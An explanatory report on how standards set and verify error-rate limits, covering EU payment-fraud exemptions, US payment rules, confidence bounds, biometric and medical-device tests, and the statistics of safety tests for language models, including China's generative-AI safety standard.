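A provider with €1 billion of remote card payments and €500,000 of fraud in a quarter has a fraud rate of 0.05%, so it may exempt low-risk card payments of up to €250. It would have to cut fraud to €100,000 to exempt payments of up to €500.

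The exempted payments can have a much higher fraud rate than the overall rate. Suppose the provider exempted €200 million of the payments, with €300,000 of fraud, and applied the strong check to the other €800 million, with €200,000 of fraud. The fraud rate is 0.15% for the exempted payments and 0.025% for the others. The provider still qualifies because its overall rate is 0.05%, although the rate for the exempted payments alone exceeds even the loosest limit.

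If fraud rises to €700,000 in the next quarter on the same volume, the rate is 0.07%. The provider must immediately report this to its national regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate is still above 0.06% in the following quarter, the provider must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250, but it can still exempt smaller ones. It may resume once the rate has been at or below the limit for one quarter and it has notified the regulator and provided evidence.

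Articles 18 and 20 are not entirely consistent. Article 18 exempts a payment only if the provider's fraud rate is within the limit, which on its own would end the exemption as soon as the rate exceeded the limit. Article 20 requires the provider to stop using the exemption only after the rate has exceeded the limit for two consecutive quarters. Article 20 is more specific, and it would have little purpose if the exemption had already ended.

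Providers calculate their own rates, so the regulation requires an audit of the method, the model and the reported figures at least once a year. An external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. In other years the auditor may work for the provider, if the auditor is operationally independent. Providers must also keep quarterly records that show fraud separately for strongly checked payments and for each exemption. A regulator who asks for these records could see the 0.15% in the example, even though the limit does not apply to it.

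The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the rules, confirmed that there was no transition period. A provider that wanted to use the exemption on the first day already needed a low enough fraud rate, so it had to have records of earlier fraud.

### A limit on live results

FIDO's laboratories test a biometric product with recruited volunteers and fakes they make themselves. Under the EU rule, the test cases come from real customers and real criminals. When criminals change their methods, the next quarter's fraud rate reflects the change without anyone having to design a new test.

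Exceeding the limit also has milder consequences than failing a certification test. The provider has to go back to the strong check, but it can stay in business. This makes it easier to set a limit as strict as 0.01%. The approach depends on having a safer fallback, which a spam filter, for instance, doesn't have.

The rate is much less reliable for small providers. The 0.01% limit for the €500 band allows a provider with €1 million of remote card payments in a quarter only €100 of fraud. The EBA and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 as about €76. If the provider averages two frauds of that size a quarter, its long-run rate is about 0.015%, which is above the limit. But if the frauds occur independently, it will have one or none, and so meet the limit, in about 41% of quarters.

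The EU rule applies its limit to the measured fraud rate, so a small provider can gain the exemption through one lucky quarter. The provider then loses it only after two bad quarters in a row. FIDO accounts for this kind of luck by applying its limit to a confidence bound.

### What the fraud rate misses

EU law gives customers up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise, but the provider calculates its fraud rate every quarter, so the rate misses fraud reported later. If customers of the provider in the example reported another €150,000 of fraud after the calculation, the true rate for that quarter would be 0.065%, above the limit for €250 payments. Article 19 does not specify how to treat late reports. An auditor can check whether the provider corrects its figures later, but by then the provider may have used the exemption for months.

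The rate also does not count honest customers' payments that the provider refuses. A provider can reduce fraud by blocking every purchase from an unfamiliar country, and the regulation neither limits such refusals nor includes them in the quarterly records. Competition gives customers some protection, because a provider that refuses too many payments loses fees and customers, but it protects small groups less if their business is worth little to the provider.

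A card payment involves at least two providers, the cardholder's bank and the firm that handles payments for the merchant. In another answer, the EBA confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a fraud rate below the limit. A provider's rate can improve because criminals have gone elsewhere. If one bank tightens its controls and €200,000 of fraud moves to a competitor, the first bank's figures improve while total fraud stays the same. Only regulators who compare figures across providers could see that the fraud had moved.

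The fraud rate depends on the share of attempted payments that are fraudulent as well as on the detector, so regulators can use the limit to judge whether a provider has fraud under control, but not how good its detector is.

### Fraud with and without the strong check

In 2024, fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote payments with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The EBA and ECB also give rates for remote card payments made without the strong check, by the reason for skipping it:

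| Reason for skipping the check | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Payment started by the merchant, such as a subscription | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.18% | 0.16% |

The fraud rate for payments exempted by risk analysis has fallen from 0.11% in the second half of 2022. It is now close to the average for all remote card payments, even though providers judged the exempted payments to be low-risk. Within the European Economic Area, card payments without the strong check had twice the fraud rate of those with it. That comparison includes payments in shops, so it does not isolate the effect of the online exemption.

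For credit transfers, by contrast, there is more fraud among strongly checked payments than among exempted ones. Providers tend to apply the check to larger and riskier transfers, and many exempted transfers are between a customer's own accounts, so the EBA and ECB do not conclude that the check is ineffective. The same selection makes the card figures hard to interpret. A provider could measure the exemption's effect properly by applying the strong check to a random sample of the payments it would otherwise exempt.

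The reference rates also seem to be much more demanding for cards than for transfers. The average fraud rate for remote transfers was about 0.001%, a fifth of the strictest limit, while a provider with the average rate for remote card payments would qualify only for the €100 band. The card average is only a rough guide, because it includes payments the rule doesn't cover.

Providers reported 26% of remote card payments made without the strong check as outside its scope, a share that the EBA and ECB consider high enough to investigate. These payments form the "Other" row in the table, which has the highest fraud rate. A provider's official fraud rate covers only payments that went through the strong check or fell under an exemption. A provider that wrongly classified risky payments as out of scope could therefore both avoid the check and lower its official fraud rate.

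The strong check also does little to stop criminals who trick customers into sending money themselves. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

### "Reasonably intended" to find fraud

Nacha writes the rules for the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for payroll, bills and other bank transfers. Its *Risk Management Topics* explains that the 2026 fraud-monitoring rule requires participants to have "risk-based processes and procedures" that are "reasonably intended to identify" payments suspected of being unauthorised or made under false pretenses. Participants must review these processes and procedures at least once a year, but the rule sets no fraud rate.

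The rule took effect in two phases. From 20 March 2026, it covered all banks that send payments and the largest other participants. These included about 175 banks that receive payments, with roughly 70% of the volume, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. Nacha removed the size thresholds in June, according to ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect*.

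After a consultation in 2023, Nacha dropped the phrase "commercially reasonable" and replaced "detection system" with "processes and procedures". The new wording lets a company comply without buying detection software, for example by having staff confirm any change to a supplier's bank details. But "reasonably" is still a matter of opinion, which the ISO/IEC drafting rules would not allow in a requirement. An auditor can verify that a company has assessed its risks, written procedures and reviewed them within the year, but has to judge whether those procedures could be expected to find fraud.

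A company may exempt payments it considers very low-risk, but it can't conclude that it needs no monitoring at all. It doesn't have to monitor payments before processing them, so it can comply even if it discovers a fraud only after the money has gone. Nacha suggests responses to a suspicious payment, such as stopping it or contacting the other bank, but doesn't require any of them.

The rule is more precise about what counts as fraud. "False pretenses" means that someone obtained a payment by misrepresenting their identity, their authority to act for someone else or the ownership of the account to be credited. The definition covers a criminal who poses as a supplier and sends new bank details, but not a seller of fake or poor-quality goods. Two auditors should therefore usually agree on which payments the procedures are meant to find, even if they disagree on whether the procedures are good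 enough.

A fraud limit like the EU's would be hard to apply to everyone the rule covers, which since June has included small businesses paying staff and suppliers. A firm that makes 50 payments a month may have no fraud for ten years and then lose a large sum to one false invoice, so its quarterly fraud rate would be a poor measure of its controls. A limit would be easier to justify for large banks, which process enough payments to measure a rate reliably. Nacha has long had a numerical limit for debits, where a company takes money from someone's account. It can investigate when customers' banks return more than 0.5% of a company's debits as unauthorised.

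### Card networks count disputes

Visa and Mastercard limit the share of a merchant's payments that customers dispute. Under its current programme, which began in 2025, Visa divides the number of fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled payments made without the card present. Visa initially set the merchant limit at 2.2% and announced a reduction to 1.5% from April 2026 in regions including the US and Europe. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. Mastercard's main programme starts at 100 disputes and a ratio of 1.5%. Merchants that exceed these limits may face fees, and their payment provider may drop them.

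The merchant can choose any fraud detector, or none. The card networks count disputes themselves, as Google does with spam complaints, so merchants can't choose a counting method that favours them. The limit covers more than fraud, since customers also dispute payments for goods that never arrived, and some dispute purchases they did make.

Merchants can manipulate a dispute ratio that counts payments instead of their value. A merchant with 2,000 disputes among 100,000 monthly payments has a ratio of 2%. If it splits half of its undisputed orders into two payments each, the total rises to 149,000 and the ratio falls to 1.3%, with no change in fraud. Splitting payments would not affect the EU's rate, which uses value. A merchant can also refund unhappy customers before they file a dispute, which helps them but hides the underlying problem from the network.

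### Making the provider pay

A rule can also leave out both the detector and the fraud rate, and make the provider bear the loss. Suppose a bank loses *L* if it lets a fraudulent payment through, and *C*, in fees and staff time, if it wrongly stops an honest one. If the probability of fraud is *p*, stopping the payment is cheaper for the bank when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

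*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The bank's share of the loss therefore affects its choice of operating point. For a €500 payment, with a cost of €5 for wrongly stopping it:

| Bank's share of the loss | Probability of fraud above which the bank saves money by stopping the payment |
|---|---|
| 15% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

The first row is close to how EU credit transfers work now. The EBA and ECB found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for card payments. They suggest that one reason for the high share on transfers may be narrow national interpretations of when a payment was unauthorised and when a customer was grossly negligent. A provider that uses an exemption from the strong check takes on liability for unauthorised payments, which gives it a reason to be careful even when its fraud rate is well below the limit.

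The UK moved much of the loss to providers on 7 October 2024, when its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse people whom criminals had tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement, which was capped at £85,000 per claim at launch. A bank may refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. Because victims can claim without showing that either bank's detector was defective, the regulator does not have to define what counts as a good detector.

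This approach works for payments because a bank can repay the lost money. It protects honest customers less well from false alarms, because *C* includes only the bank's costs. A customer whose house purchase falls through because of a blocked transfer may lose far more than the bank does. If banks must pay for all fraud but not for wrongly blocked transfers, they have an incentive to block too many.

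The EU is introducing its own reimbursement rules in a new Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament still had to approve the text at second reading. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the regulation will apply in stages from 18 to 21 months after publication, so from about mid-2028 at the earliest.

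Under the agreed text, providers must refund customers deceived by someone posing as the provider, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the provider. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* adds that the regulation strengthens requirements for monitoring payments and links refunds to failures to monitor. If a refund depends on whether the provider monitored payments properly, somebody has to decide what proper monitoring is, a problem the UK rule largely avoids. The EBA will decide part of this in its technical standards, which will set out the detailed requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*.

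## How large must a test be to show that an error rate is low enough?

Suppose a standard limits a detector's false positive rate to 1 in 10,000, and a laboratory finds one false positive in 10,000 trials. The measured rate equals the limit, but this is weak evidence that the detector conforms, because a detector with twice the allowed rate would produce at most one false positive in such a test about 41% of the time.

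A confidence bound is a more cautious way to read the result. An upper 95% bound comes from a method that, over many tests, gives a figure at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. For a single test, it is the highest true rate that the tester cannot rule out, because at any higher rate a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. A bound below the limit does not mean the product has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, since that chance also depends on how good such products usually are.

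### Tests with no failures

The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 80% confidence the 3 becomes 1.61, because ln 0.2 is about −1.61.

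| Limit on the error rate | Clean trials needed at 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 160 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.6 million | 3 million |

Testing against an error limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many trials. A laboratory can run 30,000 stored fingerprints through a matcher automatically, but 3 million trials are impractical for most tests in which a person has to judge each result.

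### Tests with some failures

When a test does produce failures, testers can use the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It applies the same reasoning to "*k* failures or fewer" instead of "no failures". The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* for which

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(*k*) = 0.05,

where P(*i*) = C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) is the probability of exactly *i* failures, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*.

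A product that fails 2 times in 1,000 trials has a measured error rate of 0.2%. If its true error rate *p* were 0.628%, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 failures would be 0.18%, 1.16% and 3.66%, which add up to 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 0.63%, so the product has not been shown to meet a limit of 0.5%.

### Where FIDO's test sizes come from

The FIDO Alliance's biometric tests need fewer people than the table above suggests, because the laboratory can compare everyone with everyone else. A group of *n* people forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The section on "Statistics and Test Size" in the FIDO Alliance's requirements applies the rule of three to these pairs:

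| People | Pairs | Upper bound with no false accepts, 95% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.061% | 0.033% |
| 245 | 29,890 | 0.010% | 0.0054% |
| 775 | 299,925 | 0.0010% | 0.00054% |

The 1% and 0.01% limits in FIDO's level table therefore match what tests of 25 and 245 people can show at 95% confidence. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, a limit ten times as strict takes only about three times as many people. The shortcut doesn't work for false rejects, since each person has only their own reference to match. It doesn't work for spam filters or fraud detectors either.

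FIDO chose these group sizes with the 95% rule but judges test results at 80% confidence. At 80%, 180 people would have been enough for the 0.01% limit, but FIDO kept 245. It was less cautious with the stricter level for remote identity checks, which tests 100 people against a limit of 0.033%. Those 100 people form 4,950 pairs, which support that limit at 80% confidence but only 0.061%, nearly twice the limit, at 95%.

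A product that exceeds the limit is more likely to pass a test at the lower confidence level. If the test is just large enough to support the limit with no failures, a product whose true error rate is twice the limit passes 0.25% of the time at 95% confidence and 4% of the time at 80%.

### When trials share people

All these calculations assume independent trials, but pairs that share a person are not independent. Suppose a matcher confuses one person in 500 with 5% of everybody else and never makes any other false match. Its false accept rate is about 0.02%, twice FIDO's limit. If the 29,890 pairs were independent, it would have only a 0.25% chance of producing no false accepts in the test. But the pairs come from a group of 245 people, which has a 61% chance of including nobody the matcher confuses, and so of producing no false accepts.

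If the group contains one such person, the laboratory should expect about 12 false accepts, all involving that person. Redrawing single comparisons at random would treat these as 12 independent errors. FIDO's bootstrap also redraws the people. About 37% of the redrawn groups leave that person out, and about 26% include them at least twice, so the simulated error rates vary much more and the upper bound is higher. The wider spread correctly reflects how much the result depended on who volunteered.

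The bootstrap doesn't help when the laboratory finds no errors, because resampling from an error-free test produces only more error-free tests. In that case FIDO uses the rule of three, which assumes independence, and the matcher in the example passes. It would be safer to count people instead of pairs. At 95% confidence, an error-free test with 245 people shows only that fewer than about 1.2% of people cause errors of this kind.

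FIDO also lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as different test subjects, as long as at least 123 people take part. Under a literal reading of the rules, the bootstrap then resamples fingers instead of people, so someone with worn skin on both hands would count as two or more independent subjects.

FIDO simulated tests of 298,900 comparisons with errors scattered at random and set the number of false accepts allowed at 23. The exact binomial bound gives 24. In a real test with errors concentrated on a few people, the bootstrap would allow fewer.

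### Who bears the doubt

Suppose that the same 298,900 comparisons are independent and that the laboratory now needs 95% confidence. With 20 or fewer false accepts, it can conclude that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. With 40 or more, it can conclude that the rate is above 1 in 10,000. A count from 21 to 39 supports neither conclusion, so the standard has to specify whether the product passes.

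*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) distinguishes the consumer's risk, that a bad item passes, from the producer's risk, that a good item fails. It reproduces a joint guide known as JCGM 106 and is published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which works to harmonise national rules for measuring instruments such as scales. Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. The consumer and the producer then share the risk, and for an item measured right at the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

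A guard band is a gap between the limit in the requirement and the value that the tester uses to decide, and it shifts the risk from one side to the other. If the tester sets that value two standard uncertainties inside the limit, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, assuming measurement errors are normally distributed. FIDO's confidence bound has a similar effect, because a product passes only if its measured rate is well inside the limit.

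The guard band can also lie outside the limit, to protect the person being measured. In OIML's example, police use a speed gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. A rule for withdrawing a certificate could reasonably require similar confidence that the product fails the limit, while a rule for granting one could require the vendor to show that the product meets it. A product with inconclusive test results could then be refused a new certificate but keep an existing one. The guide treats the position of these limits as a business or policy decision, because it depends on the consequences of each mistake.

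When the test is small, a strict rule means the vendor's product must be much better than the limit to pass reliably. The table shows tests that support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and how low a product's true error rate must be to pass each one 95% of the time, again assuming independent trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | True error rate at which a product passes 95% of the time |
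|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 584,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 1 in 133,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 50 | 633,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

With the smallest test, a vendor needs a product with an error rate almost 60 times lower than the limit to be fairly sure of passing. A product with an error rate a third of the limit would fail 63% of the time. The consumer's risk is the same in every row, so a larger test mainly benefits vendors whose products are good but not perfect. It would be reasonable to let vendors pay for more trials, as long as they choose the number before the test begins, because a vendor who could keep adding trials until the result looked good would pass too often.

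### Sampling from a production line

Factories have long faced the same problem with batches of goods, which inspectors call lots. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of ISO 2859-1, gives plans for accepting or rejecting a lot based on a sample. The customer first sets an acceptance quality limit, which ISO describes as the highest average percentage of defective items that is acceptable.

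Under an acceptance quality limit of 1%, a lot can be accepted even if more than 1% of its items are defective. Suppose an inspector checks 80 items and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective. A lot with 1% defective items passes about 95% of the time, which protects the producer, but a lot with 5% defective items still passes about 23% of the time.

This leniency makes sense because the plans are for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process. If quality gets worse, the inspector switches to a stricter plan or stops accepting lots by sample. If it stays good, the inspector can take smaller samples or skip some lots. ISO says the plans are meant to motivate the producer through the "economic and psychological pressure" of refused lots. The EU's fraud rule also relies on repetition, since a payment provider loses its exemption only after two bad quarters.

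When a lot is inspected on its own, no later inspection can correct a mistake. Part 2 of the standard therefore starts from the limiting quality, a quality level that the customer wants to reject. According to BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, a lot at that level usually has less than a 10% chance of acceptance. A one-off certification of a face matcher is closer to this case than to a production line, so a standard that copied an acceptance quality limit from Part 1 without the switching rules would give buyers much less protection than they would expect from the number.

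### A confidence bound in the text of a regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written the statistics into its requirements for continuous glucose monitors, which are sensors worn on the body that estimate the blood sugar of people with diabetes. Some send their readings straight to a device that doses insulin, so a wrong reading can lead to a dangerous dose. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the rules to US regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355, after a request from the manufacturer Dexcom.

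The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the sensor with an accurate laboratory method. It then calculates the percentage of readings that fall within a given distance of the laboratory value. For adults, "the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound must exceed" these figures:

| Sensor reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% of the laboratory value | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
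| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

The tolerance is given in mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) for readings below 70 and as a percentage for the rest. Over the whole range, the bound on the share of readings within 20% must exceed 87%.

The regulation sets no minimum number of readings, and a confidence bound makes one less necessary because a smaller study has to achieve a better result. To get a lower bound above 85%, a manufacturer needs at least 92 of 100 independent readings within the tolerance, or about 870 of 1,000. The burden of the uncertainty therefore falls on the manufacturer, which can reduce it by taking more readings.

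Separate limits for each range also keep good results at ordinary glucose levels from hiding bad ones at low levels, where errors are especially dangerous. Each pair of limits is stricter on large errors than on small ones. Up to 30% of mid-range readings may be more than 15% off, but hardly any may be more than 40% off.

Two other rules in the same regulation allow no exceptions. When the sensor reads below 70, no laboratory value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. A sensor is more likely to pass these rules in a small study. If it makes such an error once in 3,000 low readings, it has a 72% chance of passing a study with 1,000 low readings but only a 4% chance of passing one with 10,000. Two further limits apply to readings that show glucose rising when it is falling fast, or the reverse. They allow such errors in 1% of cases, with no stated confidence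 bound.

The FDA doesn't specify how to calculate the bounds. Several readings from one patient are related, like several comparisons with one face, so a manufacturer that treated them as independent would get bounds that are too favourable. Compliance would be easier to verify if the regulation required resampling by patient.

### Error bars for tests of language models

People who test language models usually give the model a fixed set of questions and report the percentage it gets right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and reporting a standard error with each score. For right-or-wrong answers with a score of *s* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

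This works for large tests with a fair number of wrong answers, but badly for rare failures. If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 trials, the formula puts the standard error at zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small tests, and recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

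Related questions cause the same problem as repeated use of the same people. One reading test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misinterprets a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error was three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. In a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in several languages, grouping the versions of each question almost doubled the standard error. A safety test with many rewordings of one dangerous request is likely to have the same problem. The tester should then treat each family of rewordings as a unit, as FIDO's bootstrap treats each person.

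Testers may also run the same prompt several times, because a language model can answer it differently each time. How much this helps depends on how much results vary between runs compared with between prompts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so most repeats added little information.

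If *R* is the number of runs per problem and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same problem, then treating all the runs as independent understates the variance of the score by a factor of

1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*.

The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. With five runs per problem, this reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 4, so 495 runs of 99 problems gave only as much information as about 125 independent trials. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most. Zhou and colleagues measured this on one kind of task at a fairly low temperature, and repeats may help more elsewhere. They also calculated that repeating problems becomes worthwhile when writing and checking a new one takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, which will often be true of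 carefully written test prompts.

The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in the test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, an interval calculated by pooling all the runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for accuracy on the test questions, and about half as wide for accuracy on the wider population. A requirement meant to protect users nearly always concerns the wider population, because users write their own prompts.

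Testers still need to repeat prompts to find those that only occasionally produce a harmful answer. If a prompt does so 1% of the time, three runs have only a 3% chance of revealing it, and by the rule of three a tester needs about 300 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), every model scored well on safety with three runs per prompt, and several models had no failures on most prompts. More runs revealed failures that the short test had missed.

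*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt, because a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave a different result from the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. But the majority result is a poor ground truth for a safety limit, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer in 8 of 20 runs would count as safe, even though a user who sent it twice would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

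Suppose a tester runs 300 unrelated prompts ten times each and sees no failures. Treating the 3,000 runs as independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. With the correlation from the programming test, the runs would count as about 390 independent trials, and the bound would be nearly 0.8%. But the right correlation for this test is unknown, because a test without failures can't show how failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count only the prompts, which gives a bound of 1%. A test with 300 questions, the minimum in a Chinese standard's refusal tests, therefore can't support a limit much below 1% at 95% confidence, however often the tester repeats each question.

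## What do existing standards for AI models require?

China has a national standard that limits how often a language model may give unacceptable responses. GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But companies in China have to register chatbots that could sway public opinion, and the standard's introduction lists registration among its uses. A company that ignores the standard may therefore have trouble launching a product.

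CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the text into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The text's drafters came from government institutes, universities and many of the companies that have to meet the limits, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

### Three limits on what a model does

| What the assessor measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Limit |
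|---|---|---|---|
| Output free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

A model has to meet all three limits. It would fail the second if it answered everything and the third if it refused everything, although it would do very well on the first by refusing everything.

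The 90% limit applies to the model, not the whole service. A note in the section on training defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. A filter that deletes bad answers before the user sees them therefore can't help a model reach 90%. With such a filter, users may see fewer harmful answers than the model produces in the test, which may be why the limit is so lenient.

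The standard also limits the data used to train a model. A provider may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people should check a random sample of 4,000 items, and at least 96% should pass. Software should also check a tenth of the filtered data, and at least 98% of that should pass. The threshold for software may be higher because keyword searches miss problems that people notice.

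### The list of risks

The list of 31 risks follows Chinese law and government policy. It has five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two risks that matter for specialised services such as medical information. The first group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Most countries restrict some of the content in this group, but many protect some of the political speech.

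The bank of questions that the model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other topics, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics.

Another country could keep the standard's tests and replace its list of 31 risks. It would still need clear labelling rules, because assessors may disagree about whether an answer harms the national image or is so unreliable that it "cannot help the user". The standard calls for written procedures for identifying every risk but does not supply them, so two assessors could apply different rules to the same answers.

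### Who writes the questions?

Appendix B describes the question banks but doesn't specify who builds them. The standard applies to service providers, and says only that regulators and outside testers may refer to it. Providers must arrange in-house safety assessments after important updates. A provider therefore seems able to write its own test, though a regulator could use different questions.

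This gives the provider a lot of influence over the result. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The provider can fill the remaining 870 places with easy questions on any of the risks. A model that gives bad answers to 15% of the required questions and none of the easy ones would fail only 8.5% of the bank, and would usually pass.

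The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Neither that passage nor Appendix B contains an instruction to keep the training questions out of the test. A model could therefore learn to handle the questions in the bank and still fail on similar ones from users, much as malware detectors could pass VB100 by recognising everything on the WildList.

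Appendix B calls for updating the question banks at least once a month. This makes it harder to train for the test, if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. It also means that scores of 95% in March and June may come from tests of different difficulty.

### "Shall be refused"

The main body of the standard contains only one of the three limits, requiring providers to ensure that at least 90% of output is free of the listed risks. It gives no percentages for refusals. Questions that are obviously extreme, or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, "shall be refused; all other questions shall be answered". The 95% and 5% limits are in Appendix B, which is labelled "for Reference".

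If read literally, this rule has the same defect as "the filter MUST block spam", because a single error violates it. "All other questions" includes even those to which the model doesn't know the answer. The rule does, however, cover both kinds of error.

Assessors presumably use the percentages, since Appendix B treats a model as compliant if it achieves them and the other expected results. But a reference appendix normally cannot relax a requirement in the body of the standard, so a regulator could cite the body to penalise a provider for a single answer that breaches the requirement, even if the model achieved the percentages.

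The 90% limit is binding, but the list of risks and the test method used to apply it are less so. Appendix A, also marked "for Reference", lists the risks, and a note points to Appendix B for the test method. A provider could argue that it had measured the rate in some other way.

The method also does not specify the model's temperature setting, how many times to ask each question or how confident the assessor must be, all of which affect the result. The missing confidence requirement matters most for the refusal tests, because they can be so small.

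### What 300 questions can show

With 300 questions, a model passes the refusal test if it answers no more than 15 of them instead of refusing. If the questions are independent and representative of what users might ask, a model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% has a 56.8% chance of passing, by the binomial formula, and one with a true rate of 93% has a 10.3% chance.

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the assessor could allow at most 8 failures. A model with a true rate of exactly 95% would have 8 or fewer failures 3.4% of the time, but 9 or fewer 6.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The table compares the two rules.

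| True refusal rate | Passes with up to 15 failures | Passes with up to 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | more than 99.9% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% | 45% |
| 96% | 85% | 15% |
| 95% | 57% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% | less than 0.1% |

The standard uses simple acceptance, so the provider and the public share the risk of a wrong decision. Under the stricter rule, a provider would need a true refusal rate above 98% to pass reliably, unless the assessor used more than the minimum of 300 questions.

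The same calculation applies to the questions the model should answer. If the results are independent, a model exactly at both limits would pass both tests about 32% of the time. The test method does not limit the number of attempts, so a provider that can retest after small changes to the model may still pass eventually.

The 90% test is more precise because each sample has at least 1,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 90% passes one check about 53% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 88% passes about 3% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%, a model could fail at most 84 questions, rather than the 100 the test allows.

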